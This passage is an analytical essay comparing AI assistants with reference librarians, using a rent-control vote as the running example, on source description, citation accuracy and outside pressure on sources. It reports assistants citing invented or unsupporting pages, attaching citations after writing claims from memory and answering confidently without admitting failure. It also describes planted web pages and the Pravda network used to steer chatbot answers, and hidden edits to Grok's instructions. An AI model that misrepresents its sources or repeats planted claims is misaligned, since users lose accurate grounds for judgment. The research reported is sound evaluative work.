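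An assistant should therefore put some of the evidence in the answer itself. If it says that a study found a fall in construction, it can quote the sentence that reports the finding, with the city and the years. A voter who never clicks the link can then see that the study was about a different kind of law. He and Liu's results give modest support for this. When details of the sources were always visible, people moved the cursor over them about 25 times on average, compared with about 4 or 5 times when they had to open a list or hover over a link to see them. Some of those movements may be accidental, since visible details take up more of the screen. Displaying sources in a sidebar also made people agree more with the claims they were reading about, which is a problem if the sources don't support those claims.

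The health rule should still apply to recommendations. An assistant can freely tell a voter that most studies found less construction under rent control, just as it can explain what a blood test measures, if it shows its evidence. But it should let him decide how to vote, as it would let a patient choose his treatment, because that decision depends on what he cares about as well as on the facts.

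### Describing the landlords' and the tenants' reports

Suppose the voter's assistant has found two reports on the measure, one from the city's landlords' association and one from its tenants' union. A careless answer might read, "A landlord lobby claims that the cap would reduce repairs, but tenant advocates have documented widespread hardship." It contains no false statement, but the voter can tell which side he is supposed to believe from the use of "lobby" and "claims" for the landlords and "advocates" and "documented" for the tenants.

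An even description would use the same facts, in the same order, with the same verbs:

- The city's landlords' association, which opposes the measure, surveyed its members. Of the 140 who replied, 84 said they would spend less on repairs if it passed.
- The city's tenants' union, which supports the measure, surveyed its members. Of the 210 who replied, 126 said they had considered moving because of a rent increase.

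The assistant can then caution that each group asked only its own members, so neither figure shows how common the problem is in the city. If it attached this caution only to the landlords' report, the caution would still be accurate, but it would single out that report, as the cross singles out the Christian novels.

The assistant can describe both reports on even terms without pretending that they are equally good. Suppose the association had hired a university economist, published her data and given up any right to review her results, while the union hadn't said how many people it surveyed. The assistant should report all of this. This is fair if it looked for the same information about both reports, even though what it found favours one side.

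Space is limited, and the two descriptions above take up about fifty words. If the assistant has to cut, it should drop the numbers of replies before each group's position on the measure. Stating the position matters most when a group's name doesn't indicate it, as with a "housing institute" that landlords fund. If the answer also cites an article from an economics journal, it should mention any funding from landlords or tenants that the article discloses.

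The voter may then ask which report to believe. The assistant can tell him that each may be accurate about its own organization's members, but that neither measured how a cap affects the supply of housing.

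## Whether citations support what is said

A fair description of a source helps the voter only if the source supports the claim beside it. AI assistants often cite sources that don't support their answers. Librarians fall short too, often by giving correct answers without naming a source.

### Citing sources at the reference desk

Reference librarians learn to cite the source of every answer. Agosto and Anderton (2007), in *Whatever Happened to “Always Cite the Source?”*, give two reasons for the rule. Someone who knows the source can judge the answer's authority and can return to the source later to learn more. If a librarian tells the voter that new building fell by a tenth after a rent law passed, the voter needs to know whether the figure came from the city or the landlords' association, and he may also want to read the rest of the report.

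To see how well librarians follow the rule, Agosto and Anderton phoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada. They asked each library five simple questions, one per call, including the date of Valentine's Day, the name of the current governor or premier, and the population of Montana. Library students had supplied the questions from their own past calls to reference services.

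Of the 125 answers, 117 were correct, but 86 cited no source. Staff gave a complete citation 7 times, a partial one 31 times and an incorrect web address once. The standard for a complete citation was lenient, since a book's title and year were enough.

Staff named a source more often when they probably had to look the answer up. Of the 25, 17 named one for Montana's population, but only 2 did for the date of Valentine's Day. Few people need a source for February 14, but a source is very useful when the answer is wrong. One librarian gave Montana's population as 281,421,906, which was the population of the United States in 2000. The librarian apparently named an encyclopedia and an almanac, so a caller who opened either book would soon have found the mistake.

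The study doesn't show what librarians do when someone asks for a source, because the callers never asked for one. They thanked whoever had answered and hung up, even when they knew the answer was wrong. Some of the staff could probably have named a source if asked. Seven of those who got the Valentine's Day question checked before replying, but didn't say where they had looked.

### Four ways a citation can fail

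A citation in an assistant's answer can go wrong in four ways, and each undermines the rule's two purposes differently. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | Example | Effect on the voter |
|---|---|---|
| The document does not exist | The answer cites a study of rent control that nobody wrote | He has nothing to judge or go back to |
| The link is wrong | The study is real, but the link opens an error page | He has to find the study himself |
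| The document does not support the statement | The study measured rents, but the answer cites it for a fall in construction | He credits the claim to an authority that never made it |
| The document supports the statement but is not where it came from | The model took a figure from a landlords' website, then linked to a city report with the same figure | He can check the figure, but not what shaped the answer |

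By checking the citation, the voter could discover that a study is missing, a link is bad or a claim is unsupported, though confirming that a document doesn't exist can take a long time. *The Librarian as a Trusted (Human) Assistant*, a post on the legal research website LLRX, describes a notice from the International Committee of the Red Cross warning that chatbots may invent references to its archives. The notice adds that a missing record doesn't mean the organization is hiding something. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia points out that it is hard to prove that a unique record doesn't exist.

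The voter can't tell when a citation supports a claim but isn't where the claim came from. This matters even though the claim has support, because a model that writes first and looks for a matching page afterwards will do the same when no good match exists, and may then cite the closest page it finds.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers usually measure support with two numbers, which come from a 2023 audit by Nelson Liu and colleagues:

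Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Citation recall = statements whose citations fully support them ÷ all statements that need a source

Suppose an assistant's answer to the voter contains ten statements. Two need no source, because one repeats his question and the other introduces a list. Of the remaining eight, five have one citation each and three have none. Four of the five citations fully support their statements, while the fifth leads to a study of a different city. Precision is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and recall is 4 ÷ 8, or 50%.

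The assistant can easily raise either precision or recall without helping the voter. If it deletes the bad citation, precision rises to 100%, but half of the statements still lack support. If it deletes the three statements without citations, recall rises from 50% to 80%, even if one of them was the most useful in the answer.

Someone also has to decide which statements need a source and how much of a statement the cited page must contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, leaves both decisions to a language model. Its instructions require a source for numbers, comparisons and other concrete claims. But a cited passage passes the precision test even if it supports only "some key points" of the statement, so a page reporting a fall in construction could pass when the answer gives the wrong size for the fall. Because studies can make these decisions differently, their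 scores are not directly comparable.

### Missing pages and broken links

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025 by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, is one of the best-known tests of whether assistants can identify a source. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

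The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time, and Grok 3 was wrong 94% of the time. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken links. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, but only 15 of its responses expressed doubt, and it never declined to answer.

This test shows that the tools guessed when they should have admitted failure, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary answers contain bad citations. Users rarely paste in an excerpt and ask where it came from, and some publishers had blocked the tools from their sites. The researchers also ran each query only once, and all of these systems are now old.

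Later studies followed the links in ordinary answers. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents of the 2025 generation. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open. Some of these pages had once existed, so they looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. It had no copies of 3% to 13% of all the cited addresses, and they concluded that these had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few may have been real.

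How often links failed also varied by subject. In a separate set of questions from experts, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine failed to open, compared with 4.0% on mathematics.

Bad links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests each link and looks it up in the archive, and let them correct their answers. The share of links the program confirmed as broken fell below 1% for all three. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model ran the same program but kept proposing links that had already failed.

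Invented links now seem uncommon in everyday use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Between 1% and 2% of the cited links were invented, and the share was similar when the researchers tested newer models directly.

### Pages that do not support the statement

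The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest international tests of how assistants answer news questions. They published the results in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and journalists then judged 2,709 answers.

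They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no sources. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini therefore accounts for much of the 31%, and the average of the four is a poor guide to any one of them.

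The Finnish broadcaster Yle called many of the references "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. When a Belgian broadcaster asked Perplexity about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity cited nine of the broadcaster's own articles, including one about train seats and another about a mumps outbreak.

The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over six months. On BBC questions, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot, but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. Answers without a direct link to a source fell from 25 of 362 to 1 of 237. Between the tests, the BBC switched from mostly paid versions of the assistants to free ones, so the real improvement may be greater. There seems to have been no later round.

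More recent benchmarks test deep research agents. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models research questions. A program checked whether each cited link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the statement. The last check is close to citation precision. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the statement |
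|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always led to real pages on the right subject, but those pages supported the statements they were cited for less than half the time. Newer models were not reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor.

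Searching more also made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the text fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to track. A user who chooses a longer search because the question is important may therefore get less reliable citations.

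These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. If a passage had one citation at the end, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it, so a model could lose points for sentences the citation wasn't meant to support. They also counted uncertain cases as failures. Other methods give much lower rates. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Xu and colleagues that classed only about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. The true rate for a typical answer is hard to determine, but even 11% is about one claim in nine.

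How often medical answers lack support depends on whether one counts whole responses or individual statements. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models and found that 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figure for whole responses is higher because a response with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported. GPT-4o is long out of date, so its score doesn't show how current assistants perform.

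Some medical answers have no citations to check. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, sent 380 requests to GPT-5.4 mini with web search available. The model searched the web for only half of the requests, and its other answers had no citations, although they averaged more than 1,300 characters. The audit is also a reason to be careful with tests that use a model through its developer interface, as many of these studies do. GPT-5.4 mini cited 31 websites in the whole audit, while the ChatGPT product cited 641 in English alone.

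### Where the support gets lost

Research agents often lose track of sources when they pass notes from one model to another. In a typical design, one model searches and summarizes pages, another combines the summaries into notes, and a third writes the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone. They checked what each model in three leading open-source agents wrote against what it had received.

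Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which used a much smaller model. TrajectoryKit often cited a page for an invented statistic that the page didn't contain. In AI-Q, extracts copied from a single page had mistakes in 3.8% of cases, but 70.8% of the sampled sentences in notes that combined several pages had a mistake. Most errors in AI-Q's final reports, however, first appeared when the last model wrote the report, and most of those were missing or incomplete citations rather than invented facts.

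Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple repairs on AI-Q. Giving the last model the original extracts instead of the notes raised precision from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling it not to use information without a citation raised precision to 91.0% and recall by about as much as the first repair. The gains in recall are small compared with the uncertainty in a test of 50 questions. The larger gain in precision from the original extracts makes sense because a model can cite a page more accurately if it has the page's own words.

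Ordinary assistants also leave out sources they have used. In the donated conversations and related tests, the citation directly after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time, depending on the system. Other citations in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited. Similarly, the librarians who checked the date of Valentine's Day didn't say where they had looked.

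At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page Amani and colleagues could find in the search records. These claims probably came from the model's memory, and they were less accurate. A language model rated the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's unsupported claims at 2.84 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation beside them. The researchers used fairly weak models as judges, though human checkers agreed with 93% of the judgments about support.

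### Citations added after the fact

Even when a cited page supports a claim, the model may have written the claim from memory and then attached a page that happened to fit, which researchers call post-rationalization. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations did not reflect real use of the cited document. This was the highest figure in one experiment with a model from 2024, so it shouldn't be read as a general rate.

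Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the work with an added control and found a lower rate, about one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested whether search agents rely more on what they find when developers train them by rewarding correct answers, as is now common. The three agents they tested added citations afterwards about as often as the model they were built from, and one was slightly worse.

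That result is unsurprising, since an agent that answers from memory earns the same reward as one that reads the page. Khan and Bhuyan used models small enough to run on free computing services, so the rate may differ in commercial assistants. Still, developers shouldn't assume that citations will improve as answers do, so they need to reward good citations separately.

Asking the assistant where a claim came from may not help either. A librarian who has just looked something up can usually remember where, but an assistant that wrote a figure from memory may respond by searching for a page that contains it. The user could not tell that the assistant found the page only after writing the figure.

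### How citations affect trust

People trust an AI search answer more when it links to sources, even if the links are wrong or invented. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports this result from an experiment on a large, representative sample of Americans. On average, participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search.

Readers do notice some bad citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people shown answers with zero, one or five citations trusted the answers with citations more, but rated those with random citations lower than those with valid ones. Together, the two experiments suggest that a wrong link persuades readers less than a right one but can still persuade them more than no link.

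Random citations are probably easier to spot than the errors today's assistants make. A reader can see from the title that an article about mumps has nothing to do with the Gulf of Mexico. But most of the failed citations in the 2026 benchmark led to pages on the right topic. If the voter sees a link to a real study of rent control beside a claim about construction, he can't tell from the title that the study only measured rents. The voter would have to open the study, and most people in He and Liu's experiment never opened a source.

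In the experiment, readers did not trust an answer with five citations more than an answer with one. This is some evidence against the worry in the broadcasters' report that long lists of links create a false impression of quality. Perplexity, for example, once listed 19 links and referred to only three in its answer. But the experiment tested no more than five citations, so longer lists could have a different effect.

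Errors can also reduce trust in the source that an assistant cites. The EBU and BBC mention a survey in which 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. A tenants' union could similarly lose credibility if an assistant credited it with a figure it never published.

### Accurate citations from one side

An answer on a contested question can score 100% for both precision and recall and still mislead. Suppose the assistant tells the voter that most studies found a smaller supply of housing, less new construction and higher rents in uncontrolled homes, and cites Kholodilin's count for each statement. The count supports all three, but the voter doesn't learn that most studies also found lower rents in controlled homes.

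Another assistant could report only the fall in controlled rents and get the same perfect scores. Both measures cover only what an answer contains, so omissions can't lower the scores. Balance needs a separate test, such as DeepTRACE's count of one-sided answers.

In the broadcasters' study, Gemini answered a question about how long Vladimir Putin had been president using two pages from the Kremlin and one from a Russian embassy. Those are reasonable sources for the dates, but the Belgian journalist who judged the answer noted that they didn't mention the two constitutional changes that had allowed Putin to stay in office. A reader who checked all three links could have confirmed the dates and still missed the most important context.

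A single accurate citation can mislead as well. One of the 16 studies in Kholodilin's count found that rent control increased the supply of housing. An assistant could write that "a study found" this and link to it correctly, and the voter would reasonably assume that the study was typical. LLRX recommends a check taken from the writer Hana Lee Goldin. After confirming that a source exists and contains the claim, the reader should ask whether the answer presents one divergent theory as the consensus. Answering that takes some knowledge of the other studies, which someone asking a librarian or an assistant for help usually doesn't have.

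Trying to improve citation scores could make answers less balanced. If the assistant leaves out every statement it can't link to a page, it will lose more from whichever side has published less. For example, a tenant's account of why she fears losing her home may exist only in a union newsletter that the search never finds. An assistant told to avoid uncited information would leave out her account and score higher. Nobody seems to have tested how often this happens. A developer could do so by asking an assistant the same questions with and without that instruction and counting the arguments for each side.

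## Outside pressure on which sources are chosen

If the city's landlords' association asks the public library, a month before the vote, to withdraw a book defending rent control, and the director gives in, the voter won't find that book there, however fairly the librarian at the desk chooses among the rest. Libraries have long experience with such requests and written rules for handling them. AI assistants come under pressure from governments, publishers, advertisers and propagandists, but their developers have published far fewer rules for handling it.

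### The library's written rules

The first defence against outside pressure is a written policy on choosing and withdrawing material, which the library's board approves before anyone complains. According to the American Library Association's *Why Do I Need a Policy?*, the policy should name who selects material, set standard criteria and list the grounds for withdrawal, such as outdated information or poor condition. The landlords' association then has to base its case on criteria that weren't written with its complaint in mind.

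The second defence is a fixed procedure for challenges, which are attempts to remove or restrict material because a person or group objects to it. Most of the steps below come from the American Library Association's *Formal Reconsideration*, which it updated in November 2026, and *Reconsideration Committees*, its rules for review panels. The last step, an appeal open to both sides, comes from the association's *Statement of Policy*.

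| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The complainant fills in a form about one book and gives reasons | Vague complaints, and long lists of titles copied from the internet |
| The book stays on the shelf during the review | A complaint that works as a removal even if it fails |
| The reviewers read the whole book | A verdict based on a few passages out of context |
| A committee applies the selection policy | One person's taste or fear deciding the matter |
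| The committee reports majority and minority opinions, and the complainant gets a written decision | A removal that nobody has to explain |
| Either side can appeal to the board | A second chance for people who want the book gone, but none for people who want it kept |

ALA also suggests limiting how many books one person can challenge, for example to one a month. The limit delays a reader who honestly objects to two books, but it stops a campaign from overwhelming staff with forms. ALA's sample text for academic libraries relaxes its own committee rule. The *Statement of Policy* rules out removal on the authority of a single administrator, but the sample text leaves the final decision to the dean, after two librarians make a recommendation.

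A bigger gap is that the procedure covers only books the library already owns. If the librarian decided not to buy the book because she expected trouble from landlords, as many of the Californian librarians Fiske interviewed might have done, nobody can challenge or appeal that decision.

The third defence concerns money. Under the American Library Association (ALA) Code of Ethics, librarians do not advance private interests at the expense of library users. The ALA's *Conflicts of Interest Q&A* says that employees who deal with suppliers should sign a disclosure form every year, and that anyone with a conflict should stay out of the discussion and the vote. Even small gifts such as free pens can count as a conflict if there are enough of them. These rules apply to board members and volunteers as well as paid staff, and they make it harder for a supplier to buy a place in the collection.

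### What US courts allow

The Supreme Court has ruled on the removal of library books only once, in *Island Trees v. Pico* (1982). A school board on Long Island had removed several books, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, after some members got a list of objectionable titles at a conservative parents' conference. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Iowa Law Barring Books with "Descriptions or Visual Depictions of a Sex Act"* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, all nine justices agreed that a school may remove books that are pervasively vulgar or unsuitable for the pupils' age. The main question, whether a school may remove a book for its viewpoint, stayed open because Justice White saw no need to decide it and the other eight justices split evenly.

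The most important case since then is *Little v. Llano County* (Duncan, 2025), decided by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. The opinion describes how officials removed 17 books from a public library in Llano County, Texas, which has about 21,000 people. Seven were children's books with titles like *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*, and two were about the history of American racism. The officials testified that this was routine weeding under a standard checklist, which lets libraries discard books that are misleading, trivial or rarely borrowed. The seven readers who sued said the books were removed because residents had complained. The county later put four of those residents on a new library board.

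In 2023, a trial judge believed the readers and ordered all 17 books returned. The case shows that a written policy with loose criteria gives little protection, because an official can find almost any book "trivial" after deciding to remove it.

On May 23, 2025, the Fifth Circuit reversed that order. Ten of its 17 judges held that readers can't use their right to receive information to challenge which books a library buys, keeps or removes. Judge Duncan argued that judges would have no workable test. An earlier three-judge panel had tried to write one, but the two judges in its majority disagreed about nine of the 17 books.

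The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on December 8, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County*. The refusal doesn't mean the Court agrees with the ruling, which binds only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. School Library Journal's *Supreme Court Will Not Hear Little v. Llano County* reported that the county's lawyer had asked the justices to let other appeals courts rule first.

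Several other cases have moved since then:

- In January 2026 a Colorado school district dropped its appeal against an order to restore 19 books, three days before the hearing, according to Publishers Weekly's *Defendants in Crookshanks v. Elizabeth School District Abandon Appeal* (2026).
- In April 2026 the Eighth Circuit upheld an Iowa law that bars any book describing a sex act from school libraries. It treated a school library as part of the curriculum, so restrictions need only be reasonably related to legitimate educational concerns. The publishers filed an amended complaint in July, as BookBrowse's *PRH initiates new phase of Iowa book ban case* noted.
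- A challenge to a similar Florida law was still before the Eleventh Circuit at the end of August 2026, according to Jensen (2026), in *The Court Case in Oregon That Could Have Book Censorship Repercussions*.

In the latest ruling, *PEN American Center, Inc. v. Escambia County School District*, Brasher (2026) wrote for the Eleventh Circuit on October 19 that members of a Florida school board can be made to testify about why they voted to remove particular books. Legislators have a privilege against such questions, but the court held that board members act as administrators when they apply an existing policy to a book. The panel was split, according to Law360's *Florida Board Must Testify In Book Ban Suit, 11th Circ. Says*. Asheim's distinction between selecting and censoring depends on motive, which a reader can't see, so sworn testimony is valuable even though the court has not decided whether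 the removals were lawful.

Escambia County also shows how officials can bypass a good procedure. Its policy provided for a written objection, a committee of at least five people who read the book, and an appeal to the board. In June 2025 the board told the superintendent to remove pornographic or age-inappropriate titles on a state list "without further review".

### Whether a collection is the government's own speech

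The First Amendment limits how the government treats other people's speech, but leaves the government free to choose what it says. If a public library's collection is the government's own speech, readers can't challenge removals from it on free speech grounds.

Duncan made this argument too, comparing a library to a museum that chooses paintings or a newspaper that chooses editorials. In his view, a library's choice of books sends the message "We think these books are worth reading," even though the library doesn't speak through Tolstoy's words. Only seven of the 17 judges joined that part of the opinion, so it isn't the court's holding, although the Volokh Conspiracy and Cahill's *Fifth Circuit Holds That Government Speech Doctrine Applies to Public Library Book Removals* (2025), a law firm's note, both report it as the holding.

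In August 2024, the Eighth Circuit rejected the idea that the government speaks through the books in school libraries, as Publishers Weekly's *Appeals Court Delivers a Mixed Decision in Iowa Book Banning Case* (2024) reported. The court's 2026 ruling let Iowa restrict books on a different ground. Library groups also oppose the idea that library collections are government speech. In a brief to another appeals court, the Freedom to Read Foundation (2026), a legal organization close to ALA, argued that the government "does not speak through the contents of library shelves".

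Duncan is right that choosing books expresses a judgment, but the judgment may only be that people should be able to read a book. That is why a library can own *Mein Kampf* without recommending it. A library that has promised to provide "all points of view" has told its readers that it doesn't necessarily recommend the books it owns. Duncan's practical argument about judges is stronger. Everyone agrees that libraries must discard books, but courts have not agreed on how to distinguish good reasons for discarding them from bad ones.

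None of this law gives the voter a claim against an AI developer, which is a private company and can leave out any source it likes. The First Amendment is more likely to protect the developer. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's curation of other people's posts as the platform's own expression, though courts have not settled how far that reasoning applies to AI.

### Government demands

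A government can choose which assistants it buys, even if it can't easily dictate their sources. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" requires language models that federal agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and to be neutral, which includes not favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

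In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Vendors have to supply documents about the model and how people may use it, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

The pressure is indirect, since neither document mentions which studies of rent control a model should cite. An agency can cancel a contract over a breach and charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service, so a cautious developer might avoid sources that an official could call ideological. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of political bias could not show it because they did not cover citations.

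Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, was more direct. In July 2025, he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested this might be a deceptive business practice and demanded internal records about how the companies curate answers. China's 2023 rules go much further and require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values".

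### Publishers' deals and blocking

Since 2023 OpenAI has signed agreements with many news publishers, including the Associated Press, Axel Springer, News Corp and the Guardian. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that the News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2024 the trade magazine Adweek reported that an OpenAI pitch offered partners "priority placement" in ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI disputed this account.

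The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI services and published the results in early 2026. ChatGPT used the *Guardian*, a licensing partner, in 58% of its answers, and the *Telegraph* and the *Daily Mail* in fewer than 4%. This doesn't prove that the deal caused the difference, because the *Guardian* is also free to read and the *Telegraph* mostly isn't. To separate the effect of licensing from that of free access, researchers would need to compare a publisher's citations before and after it signed a deal.

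A publisher's deal with an AI company doesn't guarantee that the company's assistant will handle the publisher's work accurately. In the Tow Center's March 2025 test, ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, although the paper's owner was an OpenAI partner.

Publishers without a deal often block the assistants. The BBC did so, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited it in the think tank's test. Blocking has also become easier. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and offered publishers a way to charge for access.

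A newspaper that wants payment for its reporting has a good reason to block AI assistants. But the landlords' association and the tenants' union want as many people as possible to read their pages before the vote, so they will keep them open. The more newspapers block assistants, the more an assistant has to rely on the two campaigns for local facts.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers, that ads would be separate and labelled, and that none would appear near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would stay ad-free. Google already sold ads in its AI Overviews.

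A labelled ad beside an answer is a small problem, and the advertising ban on political subjects should keep a landlords' campaign from reaching voters. But a tenant's question about how much her rent can rise also concerns rent control, and a property company might well want to advertise beside the answer.

Ads inside the answer are a greater danger. Brian Jay Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran an experiment with 179 people, some of whom used a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies. Most of them didn't notice the advertising, and many preferred the replies that contained it. None of the large developers says it sells such placements. The experiment shows that users couldn't be relied on to notice if one did, so someone else needs to check that developers keep their promise to separate ads from answers.

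### Pages written for assistants

Changing a page may be enough to get it cited by an AI assistant, without paying the developer. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, who named the practice "generative engine optimization" in 2023, found that adding quotations, statistics and references raised a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. Adding statistics is harmless, and even useful, if they are real.

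In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how easily a planted page can mislead AI assistants. He published a page on his personal website that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, put himself first, and cited a championship he had invented. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact, though Claude was not. The trick worked because nobody else had written about the subject. One planted page would have little effect on the answer to a general question about rent control, which hundreds of studies have covered. But if the voter asks about the measure in his own small city, a campaign group's page may be the only detailed source.

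Governments use the same method. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. It has few human readers, and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, thinks the network's main purpose is to influence AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's pages.

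Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues disagreed in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that August. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to say that a claim was disputed. Most of these references were on narrow topics that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a lack of better sources rather than deliberate manipulation.

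The two studies' citation rates are closer than the argument suggests, at 12% (56 out of 450) and 8%. They differ much more on how often chatbots repeated the claims, partly because of NewsGuard's prompts. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, then with a leading question, and then as someone trying to produce propaganda. It also sells data about false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. Still, the network can do harm even under Alyukov's explanation, because someone who wants to plant a claim can look for a gap or create one by inventing a story that no newspaper has reason to cover.

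In August 2025, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Part of the rise came from answering more often, since they declined 31% of questions in 2024 and none in 2025. The rate also rose among the questions they answered, from about 26% to 35%.

In October the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reported how four chatbots answered 300 questions, in five languages, about the war in Ukraine. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share was just over 10% for neutral questions and about a quarter for questions that demanded material for a pro-Russian case. These figures include openly state-run outlets such as RT, which can be a legitimate source for what the Russian government says, so they are not comparable with those from the other two studies.

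### Which safeguards have a counterpart

No large developer seems to publish a selection policy of the kind ALA recommends, with criteria for choosing and excluding the sources its assistant cites. Google comes closest by publishing guidelines on how the people who rate its search results should judge a page's expertise and trustworthiness. Its AI answers draw on the same search system, but the guidelines don't determine what an AI Overview cites, and Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews often cite different sources from those in ordinary search results.

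xAI adopted a rule similar to the one against removal by one person after two changes to the hidden instructions for its assistant, Grok. In February 2025, users found that the instructions told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns the company, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. After another unauthorized change in May, xAI began publishing the instructions and promised that no employee could alter them without review.

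In July 2025, users noticed that Grok sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and abortion, although its published instructions did not include this. xAI then added an instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs. Outsiders could notice the lookups because Grok displayed its searches, which is a good argument for displaying searches as well as publishing instructions.

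Commercial ties get much less attention with AI assistants than they would in a library. Vox mentions its parent company's deal with OpenAI when it writes about OpenAI, but ChatGPT doesn't seem to mention the deal when it links to Vox. OpenAI has announced many of its partnerships, so a determined user could find out about them, but a public announcement would not be enough to meet ALA's standard if a librarian took money from a publisher.

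Library challenges have the weakest counterpart in AI assistants. A user can click a thumbs-down button or send a comment, and the federal purchasing rules now require something similar for government staff. None of these routes guarantees a review against stated criteria, a written decision or an appeal. Google lets a website's owner file a "reconsideration request" after its staff have penalized the site, for example for spam. The tenants' union could use that procedure if Google wrongly penalized its website, but the voter couldn't. The procedure also wouldn't help if the ranking system had placed the union's page too low for an assistant to cite.

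## Testing a reference service from outside

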